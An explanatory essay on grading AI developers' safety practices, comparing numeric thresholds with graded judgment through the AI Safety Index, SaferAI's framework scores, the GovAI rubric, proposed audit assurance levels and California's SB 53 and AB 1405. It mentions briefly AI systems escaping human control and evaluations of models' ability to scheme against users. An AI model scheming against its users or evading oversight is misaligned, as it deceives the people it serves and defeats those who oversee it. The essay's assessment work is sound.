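# Numeric thresholds or graded judgment: how to assess the safety of AI developers

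## What is the difference between a threshold and a graded judgment?

Outside bodies now assess whether companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, manage its dangers well. These dangers include AI systems that help people attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. Some assessors are nonprofits that publish grades based on public information; others work under contract with a company and see nonpublic material. An assessor can reach a verdict in two broad ways. It can fix a line in advance, called a threshold, and base the verdict on which side of the line the result falls. Or it can weigh the evidence and report how good the company is, as a grade or in a phrase such as "acceptable, with improvements required".

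Larkfield, an invented developer, tests its models thoroughly, invites outside experts to test them too, protects its systems against theft and reports incidents promptly. But only the executives who want to sell the product can stop a release. An assessor scores Larkfield out of 100 on five criteria: 95 for its own testing, 90 for outside testing, 80 for security, 75 for incident reporting and 10 for independent power to halt a release. The average is 70.

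Suppose the scheme sets a threshold of 65 on the overall score. Larkfield passes with 70, but a reader of the verdict doesn't learn that nobody can delay the company's releases. If the assessor instead publishes a letter grade, and 70 converts to a B−, the reader learns that Larkfield is fairly good, but not what lowered its score or whether a B− is good enough for a company that builds dangerous systems. A third option is a pass with improvements, where the assessor accepts an organisation but lists weaknesses it expects the organisation to correct. Larkfield may then carry on, provided that within a year it gives a board committee the power to delay releases. Of the three verdicts, only this one identifies the problem, but it also leaves Larkfield free to release models for a year with nobody able to stop it.

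Real companies come close to this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit, reports that it remains unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. OpenAI has announced that a board committee will have the authority to delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns.

### What the assessor looks at

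It matters whether a verdict concerns a model, a written policy or the company itself. Larkfield's low score, for example, has nothing to do with its models. An assessor could run every known test on them without finding out who can stop a release.

Developers use capability thresholds for models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes these as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new, robust safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold has become more able, but the crossing alone doesn't show whether its developer is handling that well.

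The written policy is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, define "catastrophic" as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and admit that the line is somewhat arbitrary. They ask separately whether a framework would keep risks to an acceptable level if the company followed it, and whether the company will follow it. An assessor can make much progress on the first question through desk research, but the second depends on the people at the company and who holds power there, so reading the document isn't enough to answer it.

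In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against what they call abstraction errors, in which an assessor judges the risk of a whole organisation from only one part of it. They argue that governance and computing hardware contribute to the risk along with the software, and that a company can do harm with a model it never releases to the public.

The dispute between numeric thresholds and graded judgment is hardest to settle for frameworks and organisations. Engineers can count the security flaws a model finds, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a company's staff would speak up against a launch, or whether anyone would listen.

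That is a matter of safety culture, the shared values and behaviour that decide how much weight an organisation gives safety against its other goals. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in its report on the review meeting held after that year's accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. Writers on nuclear safety began using it before anyone had settled what it meant or how to assess it. The group tried to fix this in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer definition (NRC, 2019) refers to core values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment to emphasise safety over competing goals. *What is safety culture?*,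 a guide from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, points out that there is still no universal definition and includes "The way we do things around here" among those it lists.

The idea has since been applied to AI. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) has used this commitment in its grading material. Assessors who want to check such a commitment face a problem that the IAEA's group recognized in 1991. The group expected everyone who works on nuclear safety to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". It proposed looking for tangible evidence of intangible attitudes, and added that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. For example, an AI developer could hold every meeting and file every form on a checklist and still overrule its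 safety staff whenever a launch date came near.

### The parts of an assessment scheme

An assessment scheme can have six parts: criteria, evidence, a scale, an aggregation rule, a threshold and a consequence. Many arguments that seem to be about the threshold are actually about one of the other five parts.

Alaga and colleagues propose seven criteria for safety frameworks, divided into 21 indicators. One criterion, empowerment, covers whether the people who implement the framework have the power to do so, and Larkfield would probably do badly on it. Assessors can use public or confidential evidence. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and companies' survey answers, and says it cannot independently verify their claims. An auditor with access to internal records and staff can check more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to report this difference separately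 as an assurance level, which indicates how much confidence the conclusion deserves. A high assurance level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor can be very confident that it is dangerous.

The scale sets out the possible results on each criterion. Larkfield's ran from 0 to 100. Alaga and colleagues use six letter grades and describe each in words. For instance, a framework earns a C if it satisfies the core aspects of the criterion, leaves notable areas for improvement and shows a level of effort "just short of commensurate with the stakes". Two graders could easily disagree about where "just short" begins, and the paper lists the difficulty of telling the tiers apart as a limitation.

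The aggregation rule turns many criterion scores into one result, and it can matter more than the scores do. Larkfield scores 10 on the power to halt a release and averages 85 on the other four criteria. With equal weights, its result is 70. If the power to halt a release gets half the total weight, the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 85 = 47.5, well under the pass mark of 65. If the assessor uses the lowest score as the result, it is 10. Alaga and colleagues do not weight their criteria, though they think it unlikely that all seven are equally important.

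Other assessors rely on holistic judgment, weighing all the evidence together without a fixed formula. Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, works in roughly this way. Its staff follow guidelines, but they consider their findings together before rating each of 14 areas of an operator's performance as satisfactory, below expectations or unacceptable.

A scheme can set a pass mark for the overall score, a minimum requirement for a single criterion, or both. High scores on other criteria cannot make up for missing a minimum requirement. If Larkfield's assessor had required at least 40 on every criterion, the company would have failed despite its average of 70.

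Someone then has to decide whether to act on the verdict. The FDA, the US regulator of food and medicines, names its inspection results after their consequences. "No action indicated" means that inspectors found nothing objectionable, and "official action indicated" means that the agency recommends regulatory or administrative action. The middle result, "voluntary action indicated", means that inspectors found objectionable conditions but the agency is not prepared to act on them. This result is similar to a pass with improvements, and it shows how mild the consequences of that verdict can be. According to the FDA's *Inspection Classification Database*, the agency encourages inspected firms to send in a plan of correction within 15 days and to carry it out promptly. A pass with improvements has force only if the assessor sets a deadline, comes back to check, and withdraws the pass if the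 company has done nothing.

### Numbers and lines are separate choices

An assessor chooses whether to express results in numbers or words, and separately chooses whether a line fixed in advance will decide anything. All four combinations exist, so a threshold can be stated in words and a graded judgment can be given as a number.

Nuclear power provides the standard example of a numeric threshold. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) report that reactor designers in the United States must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. They want AI regulators to work the same way. A regulator might, for example, require a developer to show that its practices keep certain risks from AI-enabled biological weapons below 1 in 100,000, a figure they offer only as an illustration.

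The AI Safety Index gives companies numeric scores but sets no pass mark. A panel of experts assigns letter grades, which the institute that publishes the index converts to points and averages. In July 2026, Anthropic scored highest of nine companies with 2.66, a C+. The institute calls an F a failing grade but attaches no consequence to it.

A threshold written in words can trigger action just as a number can, and the clearest case is OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI requires itself to put safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The cybersecurity threshold for this level contains no figure. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in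 many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that label.

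An assessment can also be made in words and have no threshold. The 1991 report by the IAEA's advisory group ends with a list of questions about safety culture, offered to organisations for self-examination "rather than as a Yes/No checklist". No single answer or number of bad answers triggers any action.

These cases weaken the usual contrast between objective numbers and subjective words, because both depend on judgment. Anthropic's 2.66 is an average of expert opinions. To apply OpenAI's threshold, which is written in words, someone has to decide how many systems are "many" and which ones count as "hardened". The threshold did set in advance the kind of response that should follow once the company had reached a judgment about Astra.

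OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August the company was also rewriting the framework. A threshold that a company applies to itself and can change constrains it less than a regulator's threshold would. Crossing a threshold also doesn't have to lead to a ban. OpenAI released a later model with the same "Critical" label to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

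### What the verdict is for

The right form depends on how people will use the verdict. A licensing authority has to end with yes or no, so it needs a cutoff, stated in numbers or words. Wasil and colleagues want this kind of regime for high-risk AI, with the burden of proof on the developer. If the authority thinks nobody should build dangerous models without an independent brake, it should make the brake a minimum requirement, because Larkfield would pass on an average. The authority also has to say how much risk it accepts. When Alaga and colleagues wrote in 2024, AI had no universal standard of acceptable risk, and each developer set its own.

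Ranking companies requires only a common scale fine enough to tell them apart, with no pass mark. Alaga and colleagues hope that public grades will start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their frameworks to look responsible. That could happen even if every company in the ranking were far from adequate. Because a company could rank first in such a group, first place is not evidence of adequacy.

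Detail matters most for improvement. Larkfield's managers can do little with "70" or "B−", but they can do a good deal with one sentence about who should be able to stop a release. The 2024 rubric acknowledges that its criteria do not specify which commitments would be desirable, so its grades may not turn into usable recommendations. A hard threshold may even hinder improvement. Employees who think a frank answer could lead to the company losing its licence have a reason to keep quiet, and an assessor of safety culture depends on frank answers.

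The public needs a shorter verdict, because most people cannot evaluate a safety framework themselves and companies may claim that theirs is better than it is. But people can easily use a short verdict for a purpose it does not fit. For example, a customer might read a B− as permission to rely on the product.

An assessor can avoid some of this by issuing more than one verdict from the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary to outsiders. For Larkfield, the regulator might refuse a licence until someone independent can halt a release, the board might receive a list of changes to make, and the public might see the B− with the score of 10 next to it.

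## How are AI developers graded in public today?

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, gave Anthropic's safety framework 34%. The panel behind the AI Safety Index used SaferAI's set of indicators but gave the framework a B−. Neither scheme has a pass mark, so these results don't mean what they would at school, where 34% is a clear fail and a B− is a decent pass. Whether they disagree at all depends on how SaferAI and the panel arrived at them.

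The 2024 rubric from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is older than both results. Alaga and colleagues published it with sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks and left it to others to grade real ones. Its wording comes closest of the three schemes to defining what is good enough.

### How the Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its Index in July 2026. The institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards, or how good its whistleblowing policy is. They sort these into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10). Existential Safety covers a company's plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.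 For this edition, the staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five returned.

Seven outside experts then read the evidence, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators within it. When grading Current Harms, for example, one reviewer may give the most weight to military use and another to the safety benchmarks. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

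So the Index has a rule for combining domain grades but none for combining indicators. Weighting the domains equally is itself a strong choice. Information Sharing counts for a sixth of the total, and its ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Existential Safety, which includes a company's plan for keeping control of very advanced AI, also counts for a sixth, so Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing partly offsets its D+ for Existential Safety.

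The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the company mediocre or that half thought it good and half thought it poor. The reviewers did disagree in places. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, for example, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Alaga and colleagues suggested that anyone who grades by expert survey could publish the variance for each criterion along with the experts' reasons. The Index includes many of the reasons but not the variance.

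The Future of Life Institute also concedes that its reliance on observable practices may undervalue crucial factors that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. When a company publishes little, the institute finds it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, so a low grade may reflect either.

### What "absolute" means without fixed lines

The institute describes its grading scales as absolute performance standards. It also gives the reviewers a separate summary of relevant legal provisions, from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which it says "does not prescribe grading thresholds". That disclaimer applies only to the summary, so it is consistent with the institute's description of the scales.

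"Absolute" here means that reviewers compare a company with a written description, not with its competitors. The whole industry can therefore do badly, as it did in Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies received an F and the best two a D+. The remark about thresholds applies only to the legal summary. A company doesn't automatically earn a B by meeting every provision in it or fail by breaking one. Reviewers can use the laws as context and then apply their own judgment.

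Each grade has a short description. In Risk Assessment, which covers how thoroughly a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review and "no serious harm potential". For a B, external review can be limited and serious harms are well controlled. For a C, assessments are partial, there is little external input, and serious harms are "mostly controlled". A D means fragmented assessments with no external review, and an F means no credible assessment. The Current Harms scale runs from no meaningful safety failures (A) through rare (B), occasional (C) and frequent (D) failures to widespread ones (F).

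These are holistic judgments made with some guidance. Each letter covers several properties, and a real company may have some but not others. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of its models' ability to do AI research and to scheme against their users, which sounds like at least a B. A reviewer also remarked that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", which is closer to the wording for a C or a D. Anthropic received a C+. The scale has no rule for combining strengths and weaknesses, so each reviewer has to choose one.

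Taken literally, the "no serious harm potential" wording for an A rules out any company whose models could do serious harm, however well it tests them. Although the standards don't depend on the other companies' grades, "state-of-the-art" ties an A to whatever the field can do at the time, so an evaluation that deserved an A in one edition could fall short in the next without any change at the company.

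The descriptions also don't specify the lowest acceptable letter. The institute seems to think it isn't enough for serious harms to be "mostly controlled", since it comments that no company scored above a C+ and that even the strongest performers remain far from adequate. An adequate grade must then be somewhere above C+, but the institute doesn't say where.

### Rounding brings the thresholds back

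The institute converts averages into letters using the US grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A− 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and an F 0. If the usual pattern continues between those values, a B− is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0 and a D− 0.7. Averages rarely match one of these values exactly. The institute doesn't state its rule for scores in between, but the published results suggest that it rounds down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score has reached. The last column of the table shows the letters companies would get if the institute rounded to the nearest one instead.

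| Company | Score | Published letter | Letter if rounded to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

All nine companies' overall letter grades are consistent with rounding scores down. The domain grades also seem to be rounded down, because converting a company's six domain letters back into points and averaging them gives less than its published score in all nine cases (2.55 against 2.66 for Anthropic, 0.12 against 0.33 for Mistral). But the rounding rule is an inference from the scores, and one passage in the Index conflicts with it. The text above the results table gives OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.28, while the table gives the same score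 a C.

The choice of rule affects six of the nine letter grades. It also affects one of the institute's headline findings, that inadequate safety is a global problem. The institute supports this finding by citing three failing companies, one each from the United States, China and Europe. With rounding to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed.

OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the Index marks it as having dropped since the winter 2025 edition. One reviewer could have closed that gap by changing a single grade. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, each grade would have made up 1/42 of the overall score, so a reviewer who raised OpenAI from a C to a B in one domain would have added about 0.024 points and brought the company to roughly 2.30. With fewer reviewers per domain, a smaller change would have been enough.

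So the scheme applies thresholds to its reviewers' average scores, at 2.3, 0.7 and every other step, although it prescribes none for the reviewers' own grading. Most of these thresholds only separate one level of quality from the next. The one at 0.7 comes closest to a pass mark, because the institute calls everything below it a failing grade. But the number comes from a convention for grading students, and the institute offers no argument that a company at 0.7 manages its risks acceptably while one at 0.65 doesn't.

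### Scoring promises in percentages

SaferAI's method leaves much less to each grader's judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after committing to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It considers only the frameworks, not research papers or the reports that companies publish with each model. Its 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal to adapt risk management from fields such as nuclear power and aviation to AI. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

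One criterion, for example, is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance at least in words for every type of risk. A checklist explains what would count, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. The researchers then give one of seven scores:

- 0% if the framework doesn't mention the matter
- 10% for a bare acknowledgement
- 25% if it addresses the matter partially
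- 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps
- 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps
- 90% for an excellent and comprehensive treatment
- 100% for the highest possible standard

Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Within each dimension, the researchers give more weight to the criteria they think are more important.

SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and for each of the 780 scores it published the supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. A company that objects to a score of 25% on one criterion can see which sentence the score is based on. It can't do that with the Index, where each domain's letter grade is an average of private grades.

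The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. They are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark and point out that the industries they borrowed from have had decades to develop their practices. But some of the gaps are basic. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, since most of them use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%.

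The researchers estimated how much of the shortfall companies could make up with existing methods. They combined the highest score that any of the twelve companies had achieved on each criterion into one hypothetical framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. This helps answer companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because a competitor has already made each one. The combined framework scored 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis. The researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need practices that are still in development.

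The 54% figure measures what companies have been willing to write down so far. It would rise if one of them wrote down something better, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a pass mark.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit, which is that they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company that defines clear capability thresholds can score well even if it has set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and hiring an outside auditor earns credit even if the auditor lacks the expertise or independence to find anything. Companies may also break their commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The score can also understate a company's safety practices when the company does more than it discloses.

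The percentages also look more exact than they are. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between "partially" (25%) and "moderately" (50%) addressed isn't always sharp. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one across that boundary would change the total by about 0.4 percentage points, and three such moves would more than erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A separate problem is that SaferAI helped write the framework of the third-placed company, G42 of Abu Dhabi. The paper discloses this, but a reader may still want to disregard G42's 24%.

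According to the researchers, a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management. They don't specify the score above which this no longer holds.

### The GovAI rubric's line between B and C

The GovAI rubric uses letter grades, not percentages or points, for each of seven criteria. The criteria are credibility (whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it), robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny.

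The grade descriptions change gradually in how fully a framework satisfies the criterion and how much room for improvement it leaves. The wording about effort instead has a break between B and C. For an A the effort is "clearly commensurate with the stakes", and for a B it "appears commensurate". For a C it falls just short of that, and for each lower grade it falls further short.

Between B and C, the description changes from effort that seems to be enough to effort that isn't. Alaga and colleagues don't call this a pass mark, and no consequence follows from a grade below B. But a grader who gives a GovAI C is saying that the company isn't doing enough, which the Index's C ("serious harms mostly controlled") doesn't imply. The line between B and C is a threshold expressed in words, and it applies to each criterion separately, so a regulator could turn it into seven minimum requirements by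 requiring at least a B on each.

It has an obvious weakness, though, because it concerns effort. A company could work extremely hard on a problem that nobody knows how to solve and still expose the public to an unacceptable risk. The credibility criterion partly addresses this, because its standard can be higher than the best current practice. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might forbid training any advanced model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. A grader who believed that would have to give every company a lower grade, including one that had copied all of its competitors' best ideas and would get 54% from SaferAI.

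The rubric paper also advises against a single overall grade. In its example, a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else "would not be praiseworthy", but an average would make it look respectable. For those who want one number anyway, the paper suggests multiplying the scores for the rubric's three categories (effectiveness, adherence and assurance) instead of averaging them. If a framework gets 0 for effectiveness and 4 for each of the other two, the average is 2.67, a C+ on the Index's scale, while the product is 0.

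Their sample formula also gives each category a weight, but as written the weights don't affect a ranking, because they multiply together into one constant that scales every company's result equally. For effectiveness to count more than assurance, the weights would have to be exponents.

### Does a B− contradict 34%?

The two verdicts on Anthropic's framework have more in common than their form suggests. For the Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators, under the same four headings, and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but its own panel did the grading. The panel's more favorable verdict does not necessarily mean that its seven professors and policy experts were more lenient than SaferAI's researchers.

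SaferAI's 34% and the Index panel's B− could both be fair, because they are for different documents. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. The panel had version 3.2, from April 2026, and also the Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI had left out. Anthropic had rewritten the policy in the meantime. It added a roughly annual third-party review of whether the company follows its own procedures, but it also weakened its commitment to pause development, which one reviewer thought had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

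OpenAI is a better test because the panel and SaferAI almost certainly read the same version of its framework. The panel graded the 15 April 2025 version, and SaferAI's assessment included documents published as late as August 2025. Both also seem to have read the same version of xAI's framework, which dates from August 2025.

| Company | SaferAI | Index, Safety Frameworks | New version between the two? |
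|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | Apparently not |
| Meta | 21% | C− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | D | Apparently not |

OpenAI's 33% and C+ look nearly as far apart as Anthropic's two results, so new versions can't be the whole explanation. The scoring scales probably explain part of the gap. SaferAI reserves 100% for exemplary performance on all 65 points, and no company came near it. The panel also gave credit for things outside the frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework and still received a D−, in part because they have dedicated safety teams.

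The two scales also have no common unit. Treating a C+ as 2.3 of 4.3 points, or 53%, puts the panel's grade for OpenAI 20 points above SaferAI's, but this comparison assumes that both scales rise evenly and that an A+ means the same as 100%, and nobody has claimed either. A reviewer could agree with every one of SaferAI's scores for OpenAI and still think they merit a C+.

The schemes agree much more closely on how the companies rank. Both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among these five, and they differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separates by a single point. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to its more explicit commitments and Google DeepMind's heavier use of discretionary phrasing. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the panel had worked from its own indicators and evidence. The scores may also be out of date, since the Future of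 Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Either scheme helps somewhat in choosing the better of two frameworks, but a C+ and 33% for what is almost certainly the same document would give a licensing authority very little basis for a decision.

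## What verdict do audits and laws ask for?

Auditors can see more than the panels that grade public documents, but an authority can base a decision on an audit only if the auditor reaches the right kind of conclusion. Neither Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI audits nor California's new auditing laws specify when a company's risk management is good enough.

### Verifying claims and evaluating practices

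Brundage and colleagues give auditors two tasks. The first is to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The second is to evaluate the company's systems and practices against its own stated policies, the regulations that apply to it and industry best practices. Both tasks cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by those systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

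Verification can give a yes or no answer without anyone deciding how safe is safe enough. If Larkfield, the invented developer where no one independent can block a release, claims that outside experts tested a model for six weeks, an auditor can check the contracts and test logs. Evaluation depends on the standard the auditor compares the company with. If Larkfield's policy gives the head of sales the final word on every release, and the head of sales approved every one, then Larkfield has fully complied with its own policy. To find fault with it, the auditor would have to turn to the law or to best practice. Best practice may not be demanding enough either, since SaferAI gave the best commitments of twelve companies, combined, only 54%.

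Brundage and colleagues want each audit to apply predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence of safety, security and sound risk management. They concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists yet for the most capable AI systems. Companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies would have to develop one.

Until they do, much depends on the individual auditor. The proposal lets auditors set their own criteria for success, so that they don't just confirm whatever methods the company chose. It also recommends pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and criteria for success before seeing any results. Every audit would then have thresholds, and the auditor couldn't change them afterwards to suit the findings. But two auditors could set different thresholds, so a company that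 failed one audit might have passed the other. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger of "opinion shopping", where a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve of it. They want independent watchdogs to measure, among other things, whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In other industries, auditors state whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which differ in how long the audit lasts, how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust.

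| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; the company's written statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
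| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems in more depth; records of decisions and incidents; staff from different departments | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions, including internal messages about safety | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
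| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly trusts what the company says. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. AAL-4 is for cases where even a highly motivated cheat must not succeed, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms control treaties. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call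 very uncertain, start at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit and reach several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

Readers could easily mistake these levels, which measure confidence in an audit's findings, for grades of a company's safety. An AAL-3 audit of Larkfield might establish almost beyond doubt that nobody independent can stop a release, while an AAL-1 audit of a competitor finds nothing alarming. In that case, Larkfield would have the higher level but the worse result. Brundage and colleagues mostly give favourable examples because they expect companies to cooperate with auditors and to have a chance to fix problems before the results are published. This arrangement is good for safety, but if it makes most published reports favourable, the public will find it even harder to distinguish a high level of confidence from a high level of safety.

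Each example conclusion in the table reports a fact; none judges whether the company is acceptable. Where a conclusion depends on a standard, the auditor didn't set it. The release procedure at AAL-2 is the company's own. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor checks for training runs above an "agreed" size or compliance with "agreed" restrictions, so someone must have agreed on these beforehand.

### What goes into the report

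Under the proposal, an audit report gives its scope, the assurance level, the auditor's conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The scope section also lists anything the auditor left out and why, for example because the company refused access. If the company refused without a good reason, the auditor should draw unfavourable inferences, as financial auditors do. The auditor also recommends how to fix any problems and, where confidentiality allows, documents the analysis in the report.

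The proposal has no required scale and no pass mark. In its one sample of an overall conclusion, the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models "is currently low". This goes further than the examples for the assurance levels because it is a judgment about risk, but the proposal doesn't define "low". An auditor could also agree with a company that the risk from its models is high, which would show that the company is honest about its models but not that they are safe.

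Such a report resembles a pass with improvements because it includes recommendations, but the auditor doesn't have to say whether the company passed. If an auditor recommends that Larkfield give a board committee the power to halt releases, the board can't tell from the recommendation alone whether Larkfield should stop releasing models until the committee exists or can keep releasing them while it takes a year to set the committee up.

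Brundage and colleagues also want certificates to lose their validity when the facts behind them change. For instance, a certificate might be based on a particular model version and set of safeguards, and the auditor would downgrade it after a material change until someone had reviewed the new situation. Financial auditors have thresholds for what is material, but for AI there is no consensus yet on, for example, how large a change in a model's abilities should require a new certificate.

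### California lets developers write the standard

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on thresholds for catastrophic risk that the regulated companies set themselves. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that certain developers of large models must disclose how they govern and reduce risk, be more transparent about how they define and assess these thresholds, and report some safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and said it was much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

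Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish, and AGORA's *California SB 53*, a summary from a database of AI laws, lists civil penalties for violations. So the law does include a yes-or-no test, but it is whether the company did what it wrote, not whether what it wrote would keep the public safe. SaferAI's scoring rewards firm commitments, but the law gives companies a reason to word theirs cautiously, because the state will find it harder to prove a violation of "we may consider outside testing" than of "we will".

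According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. The law did not provide for an outside assessor, and California still does not require independent audits of AI developers. However, two state laws about the people who would do such audits became law on 9 September 2026.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. For a large developer, that could include checking whether it follows the framework it published under SB 53.

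Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If the field still has no accepted criteria in 2029, this exception could remove most of the requirement. When they register, auditors must name the standards they apply, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. Customers can then compare auditors' methods, but auditors still choose their own. Licensed accountants can meet the law's requirements by following their own profession's standards, if their reports cover the same subjects.

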